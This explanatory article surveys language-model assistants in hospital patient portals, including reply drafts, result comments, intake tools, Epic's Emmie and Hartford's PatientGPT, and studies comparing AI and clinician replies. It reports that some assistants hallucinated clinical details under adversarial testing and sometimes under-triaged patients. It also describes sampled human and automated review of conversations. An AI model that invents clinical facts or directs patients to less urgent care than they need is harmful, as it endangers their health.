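# Language-model assistants in patient portals: usability, trust and adoption

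## Patient portals, the growth of messaging and the arrival of language models

A language-model assistant in a patient portal is a program that writes text for patients inside the website or app where a hospital or clinic shares their medical records. Some assistants draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor or nurse edits, sends or discards. Others are conversational assistants that answer patients directly. American hospitals began trying reply drafts in 2023 and conversational assistants mostly in 2026, so there is much more research on the drafts.

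### Records, portals and in-baskets

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a health system keeps patients' records and clinicians do work such as ordering tests and writing notes. Most live trials of reply drafts have used the EHR made by Epic. The patient portal is the part of the EHR where patients log in to read results, book visits, pay bills and write to their care team. Epic calls its portal MyChart, though a hospital may rename it. Nearly 90% of US health systems now offer a portal, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

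Portal messages arrive in the in-basket, the clinician's inbox inside the EHR, which also receives test results. Patients write to ask medical questions, request prescription refills or follow up on laboratory results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covered 366 studies, found that primary care physicians and nurse practitioners handle most of these messages, mainly during working hours. In some clinics, nurses, medical assistants and pharmacists handle some of them.

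Two federal laws contributed much to the growth in messages to clinicians. The HITECH Act of 2009 paid doctors and hospitals to adopt EHRs and required them to offer secure messaging. Later, the 21st Century Cures Act required health systems to release test results to patients through the portal immediately. Hospitals could previously hold a result for a few days while the doctor read it and phoned the patient. Now the patient may read it before any clinician has.

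Patients waiting for a test result often check the portal repeatedly. *Repeated Access to Patient Portal While Awaiting Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging* (2025) used access logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, covering more than 968,000 outpatient results from 290,349 adults, to study whether patients who refreshed the portal then wrote to their care team. Those who refreshed more often also sent messages more often. Worry could easily explain both habits, so the finding does not show that refreshing causes messages. Standard advice also adds to the number of messages. In *How to use AI to prepare for a doctor's visit* (2026), a local news article from November, experts at University of Rochester Medicine tell patients who see a result before their doctor calls to ask the care team what it means for them.

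### More messages, and the time they take

During the COVID-19 pandemic, message volume rose to 157% above its earlier level, and Hu and colleagues report that it has stayed high since. *Trends in Patient Portal Messages, Office Visits, and Telephone Encounters* (Long, McAdams-DeMarco and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger study, covering the Epic records of 140 million patients at 2,067 hospitals and 47,100 clinics. According to HealthDay (2026), its main result is that the average patient wrote 0.99 messages in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153%. The two percentages have different baselines. Because 2020 already included part of the pandemic surge, growth since before the pandemic is probably larger than 153%.

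The messages have mostly added to other care. Telephone calls fell by only 6% over the same five years, according to NYU Langone, where the researchers are based, and office visits returned to between two and three per patient a year. Use is also uneven. About 42 million people, 30% of active patients, sent a message in the first three months of 2025.

Guo and colleagues, whose review runs to September 2025, describe studies in which the number of messages per patient had levelled off while the total kept rising. This can be consistent with Long and colleagues' figures if most of the rise per patient came early in the period, but comparing only the first and last years cannot show when the rise happened.

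A doctor with 1,500 patients who received all of their messages would get about six per working day at the 2020 rate and fifteen at the 2025 rate. Handling fifteen messages would take half an hour a day at two minutes each, or an hour and a quarter at five minutes each. The actual time depends on the message, since a refill request may take seconds and a new symptom may mean reading back through the chart.

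Medicare lets clinicians bill for a message exchange that requires medical decision-making and takes more than five minutes of their time within seven days. Some health systems hoped that charging would also reduce the number of messages. It did not do so at Cleveland Clinic, but the clinic's chief information officer, Sarah Hatchett, still considers the policy worthwhile, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Health systems charged for MyChart messages. The inbox kept growing anyway*.

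Physicians do much of this work in the evenings. Guo and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,700 physicians in which requests for medical advice were associated with more after-hours work, especially for specialists compared with primary care physicians. Robeznieks (2025), in *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up*, reports a 9.9% rise in off-hours EHR time for medical subspecialists.

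Researchers have repeatedly linked this load to burnout, the exhaustion and detachment that lead some clinicians to cut their hours or leave. Volume seems to matter more than tone, since the negativity of messages did not appear to contribute much in Guo and colleagues' review. These findings are associations, and short staffing could cause both long inboxes and tired doctors. According to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*, an editorial published alongside Long and colleagues' study recommended that health systems set aside time for the inbox in clinicians' schedules, which requires no AI.

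### What a language model is

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes whole paragraphs by repeating this prediction, one fragment of a word at a time. Most of the live trials use OpenAI's GPT-4. The text the model receives is called the prompt, and for a reply draft it contains the patient's message and instructions. One hospital prompt, which Snider (2026) presented to nurses in *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring*, tells the model to write as an experienced clinician in the department.

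Training gives a language model general medical knowledge but no information about a particular patient, such as their potassium level. Developers supply missing information through retrieval, in which other software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Vanderbilt Health, for instance, pairs each question patients send its message assistant with the hospital's triage protocols, which are rules for deciding how urgent a problem is and who should deal with it. Chart grounding, which is retrieval from the patient's own record, makes errors less likely but does not rule them out. A hallucination is a fluent statement with no basis in the facts or in the documents supplied, such as a reference to a blood test that never took place. *Hospitals roll out chatbots* (Palmer, 2026) reported that PatientGPT, a portal assistant that reads the patient's record, still hallucinated clinical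 details when testers tried to make it fail.

### From reply drafts to portal assistants

Microsoft and Epic announced on 17 April 2023 that they would build OpenAI's models into Epic's software (Microsoft, 2023). UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Wisconsin and Stanford Health Care were among the first to try automatic drafts of replies to patients. By June, a small group of physicians at UC San Diego could start from a GPT-4 draft when they answered a MyChart message.

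The models that write the drafts have changed several times since. The health system in Snider's timeline checked 200 messages in August 2024 while moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, went live that September, and was using GPT-5.1 by April 2026. Most published trials tested GPT-4 or an older model, so their results come from models that at least some hospitals no longer use.

In August 2025 Epic named its AI product for clinicians Art and its product for patients Emmie. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM* reported that Emmie would explain results, answer open-ended questions and schedule visits, while Art would prepare summaries for doctors. Some of these features were still only planned, and a virtual assistant for MyChart was planned for the following year. At first Emmie mainly helped patients navigate the portal, make appointments and deal with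 bills.

The conversational version, Ask Emmie, followed in March 2026. According to HIT Consultant (2026), Sutter Health in California was the first to go live, with a test group of fewer than 100 people. Reid Health (2026), which serves a rural area of Indiana and Ohio, tried it on its own employees before opening it to patients on 12 May. Patients had to switch on a setting for preview features, and the assistant worked only in English.

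Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut instead used a tool from K Health, an AI company in which it owns a stake. The tool, PatientGPT, began in March 2026 with a pilot of nearly 400 conversations (American Hospital Association, *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT*, 2026). In mid-April Hartford began offering it to tens of thousands of established patients. Novant Health announced in July that it would put PatientGPT into MyChart across the Carolinas (Pennic, *Novant Health Partners with K Health*, 2026), and Atlantic Health in New Jersey began a trial in August (Pennic, *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart*, 2026).

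Oracle (2026), which sells a rival EHR, made its own AI-powered portal generally available in the United States on 12 August. Patients can ask it about their diagnoses or a trend in their cholesterol. Oracle designed it not to give diagnoses or treatment recommendations, and it marks AI-written text with a coloured bar.

In *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026), Epic announced at the end of August that another health system had adopted the assistant. By September, clinicians at Memorial Hermann in Houston were using Epic's Art to draft plain-language notes on test results, which they review before the patient gets them (Memorial Hermann, 2026). These notes may answer patients' questions before they are sent. Landi's *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (2026) reports that on 21 October Epic released Connectors, which lets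 Emmie and Art look things up and carry out tasks in other companies' apps.

These announcements make the spread look wider than it is. Epic (2026) stated in March that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, but that figure covers every tool, including those for billing and note-taking. Atlantic Health's figure of 7.5 million is the population of its region. MarketScale credits Ask Emmie with saving the Ochsner health system more than 1,000 hours of call-centre work over ten months, a figure that circulated in August 2026. Ask Emmie had then existed for about five months, so part of the saving must have come from the older Emmie or something else. None of these figures counts the patients who have typed a question into a portal assistant.

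### Portal assistants and consumer chatbots

Patients began asking chatbots about their health before their hospitals offered one. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care, and early in 2026 several technology companies released health versions of their chatbots, including ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Microsoft's Copilot Health. Hospitals are adding assistants to their portals partly in response, because they would like these conversations to happen where they can arrange the next step in care and keep the patient.

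Portal assistants and consumer chatbots may run on much the same models; Vanderbilt's assistant uses one from OpenAI. But a portal assistant starts with the record the hospital already holds, whereas a consumer chatbot often depends on what the patient types or uploads. The portal assistant can also book the visit it recommends. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026) explains that HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, covers the hospital's tool but not most consumer products. A hospital that puts its name on a chatbot also takes on more liability for wrong answers.

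Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at Mount Sinai in New York, told Palmer that a chatbot tied to a health system is "structurally safer" than one with no way to get the patient an appointment. That seems right, though the tie helps only if the assistant recognises that the patient needs an appointment. Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, found the idea tempting but thought that "we're not there yet". Palmer concluded in April that the benefit to patients remained largely unknown. The two groups are also becoming harder to tell apart. General Medicine, a digital health company, pulls patients' charts through the exchanges that hospitals use to share records, and Amazon's health assistant comes with an offer of telehealth appointments.

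For any of these tools, three questions need separate answers: whether people can complete the task without much effort, whether those who could use the tool do, and whether they should depend on what it tells them. Hartford's pilot shows how easily these questions are confused. Its 400 conversations are evidence that patients could use PatientGPT, but they don't show what share of patients would choose to. The pilot also turned up no apparent safety problems, which bears on whether patients should depend on the tool, and K Health's founder, Ran Shaul, said, "We think we passed the test." But about two times out of three, an error that occurs once in every thousand conversations would not appear in a run of 400.

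## Four ways to put a language model between patient and care team

Hospitals have placed language models at four points in the exchange between patients and care teams. A model can draft the clinician's reply to a message, draft the clinician's comment on a test result, help the patient write a message, or answer the patient directly. The model may be much the same in all four designs, but they differ in how much of the patient's record it receives, who reads its text first, what the software keeps afterwards and when a clinician becomes involved.

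| Design | What the model receives | First reader of its text | When a clinician comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply draft | The patient's message and selected parts of the chart | Clinician | Before the reply goes out |
| Drafted result comment | New test results, sometimes with earlier ones | Clinician | Before the comment goes out, though the patient may already have the result |
| Message assistant | The patient's question and the hospital's triage protocols | Patient | After the patient sends the message |
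| Portal assistant | The patient's question and the parts of the record the hospital opens to it | Patient | When the assistant refers the patient or the patient asks for someone |

In a hypothetical case, a 46-year-old woman takes a weekly weight-loss injection, and her doctor raised the dose two weeks ago. On a Tuesday evening she writes through the portal that her stomach has hurt since Sunday and asks whether that is normal with the shot. It may well be, since stomach upset is one of the most common side effects of these drugs. But the drugs also carry warnings about inflammation of the pancreas and gallbladder disease, and a scan two years ago showed that she has gallstones. Her latest clinic note covers the new dose but not the scan. A good answer depends on how bad the pain is, which she has not said, and on the gallstones, which she may not think to mention.

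### Reply drafts

Her message goes to the clinic's in-basket, where the software first determines whether to draft a reply. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked at Stanford in July and August 2023. Stanford excluded messages in languages other than English, messages with an attachment and messages sent by a relative or other proxy. If the woman had attached a photograph of her injection pen, her doctor would have found no draft. Of the 12,844 messages that clinicians answered, 75% had a draft, 20% had none because of the exclusions, and 5% had none because of technical limits, such as too little computing power or too much text.

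Stanford then sent the message to Epic, where GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned it to one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Epic chose this model to save money and computing power. Each category had its own prompt. GPT-4 received that prompt with the patient's message, the last clinic note, and selected items from the chart, such as name, age, department and allergies.

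A message's category can determine which parts of the chart the model receives. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) studied Epic's standard prompts at NYU Langone while the system was writing drafts but not yet showing them to clinicians. The prompt included recent results for a message about laboratory results, and the list of current medicines for a refill request. The woman's message could reasonably be classified as a medication question or a general one, and the wrong choice could leave out a fact the model needs.

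Hospitals also differ in how much of the chart they give the model. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes templates at UW Health that fetched the most recent clinic note and details such as medicines, laboratory results and allergies. At the primary care site in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, the model received medications but no clinic notes. In the constructed case, UW Health's prompt would probably include the recent dose increase. The other site's prompt would include the drug but not the doctor's reasons for raising the dose. Neither would include the gallstones unless someone had copied them into the latest note.

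The rest of the prompt consists of instructions. UW Health's clinical informaticists wrote the first version, and in August 2023 a team of prompt engineers replaced it with one they developed more systematically. They had ChatGPT paraphrase a prompt 20 times and kept the five versions with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. They added sample replies, generated five answers from each version, and chose the version whose answers were closest to expert-written ones.

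This method favours wording that the model can easily predict, and it can miss changes in meaning. Four of the five finalists told the model to avoid mentioning other doctors. The third-ranked version instead told it not to "make referrals to other physicians", but a patient with stomach pain may need a referral. The top-ranked version did not contain this error. But the team had tried to make sure that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so someone still has to read prompts as closely as clinical protocols.

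UW Health could change the prompt but not the model's settings, which Epic had fixed. Epic limited each draft to 500 tokens, or roughly 350 to 400 words. It also set the temperature to 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at this setting the same message could produce different drafts.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* that a draft usually appeared in less than a minute at UC San Diego. If none was ready after four minutes, the doctor received the message without one. The patient still gets no answer until the doctor opens the in-basket, which may be Wednesday morning for a message sent on Tuesday evening.

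The doctor sees the patient's message and the draft reply together, with one button to start from the draft and another to start a blank reply. At UC San Diego, replies that began as drafts included by default a line stating that software had generated part of the message and that the named doctor had reviewed and edited it. UW Health told patients in general that AI might help with replies but did not label individual messages.

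The EHR's audit log records when the clinician last opened the message, when they pressed a button to reply, which button it was, and when they sent the reply. Researchers use these entries to calculate reading time and writing time. Stanford counted a draft as used when the clinician pressed the button to start from it, even if they then deleted everything and typed a new answer. UW Health also compared each draft with the message sent, and it gave clinicians a thumbs-down button for poor drafts.

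Tai-Seale and colleagues include a draft that is close to the constructed case. A patient who was losing weight on a prescription drug wrote that the pharmacy had the 1.75 mg dose in stock. The draft offered to prescribe that dose and recommended an appointment to discuss the change. The doctor kept the greeting, the encouragement about the weight loss and the good wishes for a trip to Thailand, but removed the offer. The doctor instead explained that the dose was fairly high and that the pharmacy had said it could not be split, and asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects. The draft had also promised to check the patient's records for any tests that were due. The doctor had already checked, and wrote that none were needed before the next visit.

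Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a higher-stakes case, in which a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI drafted a reply explaining that the medication might require some changes to her diet, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

In both cases the draft answered when the doctor wanted to ask something first. A draft for the woman with stomach pain would probably be sympathetic, attribute the pain to the injection and suggest an appointment. Her doctor would still have to ask how severe the pain is and whether she is vomiting, and know about the old scan or look for it.

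### Drafted comments on test results

When the results of a blood test come back, a language model can draft the note explaining them. In this design, the result starts the process, and the model may never receive the patient's own account of the problem.

Stanford built such a tool for laboratory, imaging and pathology results, and primary care clinicians tried it from January to March 2025. Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025) report in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* that Stanford chose Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was fast, followed the prompt closely and wrote comments that resembled clinicians' own. At least some drafts drew on the patient's earlier results, which one clinician found useful for comparison. Several clinicians wanted the model to receive more information, including notes from recent visits.

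The constructed case shows why. The woman's level of lipase, an enzyme from the pancreas, is above normal. A modest rise means less in someone who feels well than in someone who has had stomach pain for three days and takes a drug that carries a warning about the pancreas. A model that has the number and the normal range but not her message cannot make that distinction. The doctor who reads the draft can, if they remember her message while working through a list of results.

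Results from one order also arrive at different times. When a new one came in, Stanford's tool rewrote the comment for the whole order, which one clinician called clunky because the other results already had comments. Other clinicians complained that drafts skipped some of the tests. The woman could get a reassuring note about her blood count on Wednesday and a different one about her lipase on Thursday.

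The clinician reads the draft before anyone else, but the patient may see the result first because the portal releases it immediately. By the time the comment arrives, the woman may have spent an evening searching the web for lipase. At Memorial Hermann, Epic's Art writes the draft while the clinician looks at the result in the in-basket. After a pilot at one clinic in December 2025, the health system had sent more than 55,000 such messages by September 2026. The health system can also report the time clinicians save per comment and the number of follow-up questions from patients, so the software evidently tracks which comments began as drafts.

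### Help with writing the message

Patients often leave out information the clinician needs when they first write, and reply drafts and result comments don't address this. *Using large language model to guide patients* (Liu, Wright and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of five million messages in which about 30% of conversations had three or more messages. Each extra round can add a day or more, and some patients never answer the clinician's question.

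The idea of having a model ask patients for missing details came partly from models that draft replies to them. In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, models sometimes replied with a series of questions instead of an answer, as clinicians in the training data had often done when they needed more information to settle on a plan. The researchers suggested that a model could ask patients these questions while they were still writing their messages.

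Liu and colleagues at Vanderbilt had three models write follow-up questions to patients' opening messages from seven real conversations, which two physicians had picked. Five physicians then rated the models' questions and the care team's actual questions without knowing which were which. One patient had described a dull pain under the right ribs and suspected the liver or gallbladder. The care team had asked about other symptoms and how long the pain had lasted. GPT-4, given a detailed prompt, wrote eight questions, which covered fever, yellowing skin, pain severity from 0 to 10, possible pregnancy, and whether the patient had had similar pain before and learned the cause.

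Across the seven conversations, the physicians rated GPT-4's questions higher than the care team's for completeness (3.6 vs. 1.9 out of 5) but lower for clarity (3.2 vs. 4.2). With seven conversations and five raters, the study shows that the idea is workable but is too small to measure its value. Thorough questions also make messages longer, so they take more time to read.

On 1 April 2026, Vanderbilt Health began introducing a tool based on the same principle at a single primary care clinic. A patient who selects "medical question" in the portal can use the assistant, which asks a few short questions and then drafts a fuller message. The patient can stop answering at any point, edit the draft or send the original wording. Besides the triage protocols, the software gives the model Vanderbilt's instructions for routing patients and national guidelines for telephone nurses, to steer it towards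 the questions a Vanderbilt nurse would ask. Vanderbilt designed the assistant to give no medical advice and to keep the patient's plain wording instead of adding clinical terms.

In the 2024 study, a model that Vanderbilt had trained on its own messages wrote the top-rated questions in five of the seven conversations. The live tool instead uses a general model from OpenAI and supplies the hospital's rules through retrieval. One likely attraction is easier upkeep, since staff can replace a document when a protocol changes without retraining a model.

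Vanderbilt Health's description of what the model receives mentions protocols and guidelines but not the patient's chart. Liu and colleagues left such details out of their 2024 study because they did not want the questions to cover facts that the clinician could find in the EHR, such as current medicines and allergies. But a model without the medication list cannot connect a stomach pain with an injection that the patient has not mentioned. The woman in the constructed case did mention her shot. The assistant might ask where the pain is, how bad it is, whether she has vomited and whether she has had similar pain before, and the last question might remind her of the gallstones. Her doctor would then open a message containing most of the relevant facts. If the hospital also used reply drafts, the drafting model would have them too.

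Only the patient reads the assistant's questions and draft before the message is sent. The care team then receives it like any other message. Vanderbilt is tracking how patients use the tool and whether they get answers sooner. Its announcement does not address what happens if the woman rates her pain at nine out of ten on a Tuesday evening. A more complete message will not help her unless the assistant also directs her to urgent care or someone reads the message that night.

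### Assistants that answer from the record

Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the Dartmouth research, said in July 2026 that he did not expect portals to reply to patients without a clinician editing the text first. By then, Epic's Ask Emmie and Hartford HealthCare's PatientGPT were already answering patients, but under their own names rather than the doctor's. The designers of such an assistant must decide which parts of the patient's record it may use.

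Epic states that Emmie can refer to notes from a recent visit, laboratory results and past messages. Sutter Health's *Emmie*, a question-and-answer page for patients, adds that the assistant can access only what the patient could open in the portal. The same limit applies when a parent or carer has permission to view someone else's account. This makes privacy easier to manage, because the assistant cannot reveal anything that the person typing could not have found in the portal. However, Sutter's Emmie cannot draw on records from other health systems that exchange data with Sutter. If the woman had her scan at a different hospital, the assistant's answer would not take it into account.

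*Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest published account of a portal assistant's instructions. The tool, tested at UC San Diego, ran GPT-4.1 inside MyChart's test results page, in a copy of the portal separate from the one patients normally use. Volunteers tried it on their own test results in July and August 2025 and found it easy to use. The prompt told the model to give accurate information "based solely on the test results provided", to "never invent or assume results not present in the data", and to write at a sixth-grade reading level, which suits a reader of about eleven or twelve.

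These rules are only instructions in a prompt, and catching the model when it breaks them would require a separate check of its answers. The researchers read some answers early on, but they did not log the assistant's output or review it systematically for errors. Epic has since built an automated test in which software simulates thousands of patients of different ages and reading abilities, a second model grades the answers, and people occasionally audit the grader. This test can improve the assistant before patients use it, but it doesn't show what the assistant told a particular patient.

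A model can also follow the rules and still leave out something important. One patient with a pathology report on polyps found during a colonoscopy asked, "How much should I be worried about these polyps?" Tai-Seale and colleagues comment that the patient would have benefited from knowing which questions to ask, and that such patients should learn that a polyp of this size needs continued surveillance even when the tissue is benign. A pathology report does not have to mention follow-up, so a model that must rely on the report alone is unlikely to mention it.

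The woman in the constructed case would run into the same limit. If she opened her blood results and asked about the lipase, an assistant under these rules could explain what the enzyme is and tell her that her level is above normal. It could not properly discuss the injection, because that is not a test result. It could explain the gallstones in simple words, but only if she thought to open a two-year-old scan.

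Sutter's Emmie has access to more of the record and could in principle find both the scan and the prescription. It answers general health questions and summarises the chart, but it does not diagnose or give personalised medical advice. It cannot book an appointment or write to the care team, though it may suggest that the patient do so. Oracle's portal, by contrast, combines explanations of the record with scheduling in everyday language, according to Pennic (2026) in *Oracle Health Launches EHR-Integrated AI Assistant for Plain-Language Records*.

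Sutter does not store Emmie's chats in the legal medical record, and a patient's doctor will not see them. Some patients may ask more freely because of that, but anyone who describes a pain to Emmie and then contacts their doctor has to describe it again.

### PatientGPT's two modes

Hartford HealthCare's PatientGPT comes closest to doing a triage nurse's job. Patients log in to the portal and authorise it to read their Epic record (HealthTech, *Moving Toward a More Seamless Patient Experience With AI*, 2026). It can then draw on their medical history, medications and visits at Hartford (Cheney, *Is Patient-Facing AI a Trusted Source of Information for Patients?*, 2026). Hartford restricts it to adults in Connecticut.

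Palmer describes two modes. When a patient asks a general medical question, PatientGPT answers openly from a large body of medical knowledge and sometimes includes details from the chart. In her example, which closely resembles the constructed case, a patient asks about gut pain while taking the weight-loss drug Mounjaro, and the chatbot refers to the patient's prescription in its answer.

When patients ask about their own symptoms, as they did in about a third of conversations during early testing, PatientGPT switches to a medical intake. It still converses, but its questions draw on fixed clinical flowcharts and its tone becomes more clipped. Once it has enough information, it directs the patient to an emergency room, urgent care, Hartford's 24-hour telehealth service or their primary care doctor. If the patient needs urgent or emergency care, it stops answering questions. Presumably this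 keeps a frightened patient from talking the chatbot into a milder recommendation.

The flowcharts make the intake more predictable than open conversation, because the same answers should lead to the same place. But patients answer in their own words. If the woman writes that the pain "goes right through me", the language model presumably has to recognise this as pain spreading to the back, which can be a sign of trouble in the pancreas. In Hartford's own tests, PatientGPT sometimes under-triaged, directing people to less urgent care than they needed.

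The change of mode also depends on how a patient words the question. "Can this injection cause stomach pain?" sounds general, while "My stomach has hurt since Sunday" reports a symptom. The woman's message does both. If PatientGPT treated it as general, she might get an accurate account of side effects but no questions about how ill she is. Padmanabhan Premkumar, who heads Hartford's medical group, told HealthTech that PatientGPT can respond to a routine medication question with follow-up questions, to find symptoms that the patient does not realise are serious.

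K Health describes the parts around the model in *The Intelligent Front Door*, a page for prospective customers. Each health system controls a Policy Document that sets where patients go, and chooses its own thresholds. Clinical Protocols determine when the software hands a conversation to a nurse, who receives all of it. Two components, the Supervisor and the Judge, score conversations against these rules, and the automated evaluation gives a pass or a fail, the clause involved and a reason. This is a vendor's account of its own product. The arrangement makes a hospital's triage policy explicit and easy to inspect, but it also lets the organisation that provides visits decide how readily to recommend them.

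It is less clear whether the automated reviewers can stop a bad answer. At launch, Hartford HealthCare and K Health described independent agents that assess responses, which could mean that each answer waits for approval. HealthTech and Palmer describe an agent that reviews conversations, which may be too late for the patient unless someone follows up.

During the pilot, a clinician monitored every conversation. Since the wider launch in April, clinicians have read a random sample of about 20 conversations a day, while the reviewing agent checks all of them. Hartford expects to have invited more than a million adults by the end of 2026. If one in a hundred of them had one conversation a month, there would be about 330 conversations a day, and clinicians still reading about 20 would see about 6% of them.

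A patient can share a conversation with the care team. According to the Hartford Courant's *Your lab results could soon be explained by AI* (2026), PatientGPT produces a summary that the patient can copy into a portal message, and clinicians can review structured summaries before a visit. HIT Consultant reported that Atlantic Health's version offers an appointment with a virtual primary care doctor within the hour.

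If the woman's pain is moderate, PatientGPT might offer her a telehealth visit on Tuesday evening, and the doctor could start from a summary of what she typed. If the pain is severe, it should direct her to an emergency room and end the conversation, leaving her to get there herself. If she closes the chat without booking anything, a clinician will probably read it only if it is in the day's sample, the reviewing agent flags it or someone opens the summary before a later visit.

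## What makes a reply to a patient good

Researchers who compare AI drafts with clinicians' own replies often ask judges to rate "quality", which covers at least seven different things. The table applies them to the woman in the constructed case, who has had stomach pain since Sunday, takes a weight-loss injection and has gallstones on an old scan.

| Quality | Meaning | A failure in the constructed case |
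|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The statements are true | Telling her the injection cannot affect the pancreas |
| Completeness | Nothing she needs is missing | Leaving out the signs that should send her to hospital |
| Relevance | The reply fits her question and her record | General advice that ignores the gallstones |
| Empathy | The reply acknowledges how she feels | A list of side effects with no word about three days of pain |
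| Brevity | The reply is no longer than it has to be | Four paragraphs on how the drug works |
| Clear next step | She knows what to do and when | "Follow up as needed" |
| Asking for missing information | The reply requests the facts on which the answer depends | Reassuring her without asking how bad the pain is |

Improving one quality can worsen another. Listing every warning sign makes a reply more complete but longer, and asking the patient three questions delays the answer. Two judges may both give a draft four out of five for different qualities.

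Researchers measured empathy in nine of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, and accuracy in seven. Some counted a reply as complete if it contained the essentials, others only if it went well beyond them. The review lists no measure of whether a reply asks for missing information. Clinicians took part in 21 studies, while patients or other lay people judged replies in only five. No study involved patients who had received an AI-drafted reply, and 16 took place outside live clinical work.

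### The 2023 forum study

The best-known early comparison, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), drew 195 questions at random from a public forum where verified physicians answer strangers. The forum was Reddit's r/AskDocs and the chatbot ran GPT-3.5, according to UC Riverside's *Dr. ChatGPT* (2025). The researchers entered each question into a fresh chatbot session, and licensed health professionals then compared the physician's answer with the chatbot's, in random order and without names (Physician's Weekly, 2023).

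The judges made 585 evaluations, three per question, and preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of them. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians', according to Healthcare Economist's *AI outperforms physicians in answering patient's questions* (2023). For empathy, the figures were 45.1% and 4.6%.

These numbers are weak evidence about portals. A physician on Reddit is a volunteer who cannot see the patient's chart or order a test, and will probably never hear from the patient again. People who post there know they are writing to strangers, so they tend to explain their situation, whereas a portal message often continues a conversation from the last visit. Hu and colleagues left forum studies out of their review for similar reasons.

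Later models do well on the same kind of question. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, more than 90% of ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were favourable on nine of ten criteria, and GPT-5 reached that level on seven. For the physicians' Reddit replies, at least 45% of ratings were unfavourable on nine of the ten. This is good evidence that current models can answer self-contained health questions. But a portal reply also has to fit the patient's history, which forum questions cannot test.

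### Ratings by clinicians and by lay readers

The chatbot's large lead shrinks in a comparison with replies that care teams sent through a portal. Small and colleagues recruited 16 primary care physicians in autumn 2023 and showed them replies to real messages at NYU Langone without revealing whether GPT-4 or staff had written them. On a five-point scale, the physicians gave GPT-4's drafts 3.53 for information and the staff's replies 3.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The drafts scored higher on communication style, at 3.70 against 3.38. The physicians would rather have started from the draft than from a blank page in 69% of cases, and from the staff's reply in 65%.

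Among the replies physicians rated poorly for their information, they called 62% of the human replies incomplete, against 33% of the drafts, and 13% of the human replies irrelevant, against 30% of the drafts. Some physicians commented that the drafts missed how urgent a message was. The drafts also required about an eighth-grade reading level, roughly a year and a half of schooling above the human replies, which matters more to patients than to the physicians who rated them.

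Two features of the study limit what the tie on information can show. The researchers dropped about a third of the messages they screened because nobody could judge a reply without outside facts, such as a laboratory value. Relevance to the particular patient matters most in those messages. The judges also barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, they scored 0.11 for information, 0.09 for style and 0.01 for whether a draft was usable. A different panel of 16 could plausibly have ranked individual drafts quite differently.

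Lay readers show a clearer preference for the AI's replies than clinicians do. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 30 volunteers from a Stanford research registry rated replies to 59 real patient messages. Their satisfaction averaged 3.96 out of 5 for the AI's replies and 3.05 for the clinicians'. Six clinicians separately rated information quality and empathy. The lay readers were most satisfied with the AI's answers to cardiology questions, while the clinicians rated its endocrinology answers highest. The study covered only three specialties, so this is weak evidence that the two groups really disagree, but it does show that satisfaction can't be used as a measure of clinical quality.

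Length probably explains part of the gap. The AI's replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' 254. Longer clinician replies got higher satisfaction scores, but length made no clear difference among the AI's replies. Kim and colleagues suggest that very short answers may lower satisfaction. The comparison also favoured the AI because the researchers had selected its best-rated version, while the clinicians' replies came from their routine work.

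Readers also judge a reply by who they think wrote it. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, which repeated the Reddit comparison with lay readers, found that they rated the chatbot's answers as more empathic than the physicians', but gave the highest scores to chatbot answers they believed a physician had written. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) found that its 1,455 respondents preferred AI-written replies by 0.30 points out of 5, but were less satisfied when they knew AI had written them.

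Patients are the right judges of whether a reply is clear and kind and answers their question, but they usually can't tell whether it is correct or leaves out something important. Clinicians who have the chart can judge this, though the NYU Langone ratings suggest that several need to read each reply.

### Angry messages

Sometimes the best reply to a patient's message is a phone call or an appointment. *Generative artificial intelligence responses to patient messages in the electronic health record* (Baxter, Longhurst and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's answers to 50 messages with a negative tone, sent to UC San Diego physicians in 2020, with what the care team had done. The care team had given several patients a phone call, a video visit or an appointment instead of a written answer.

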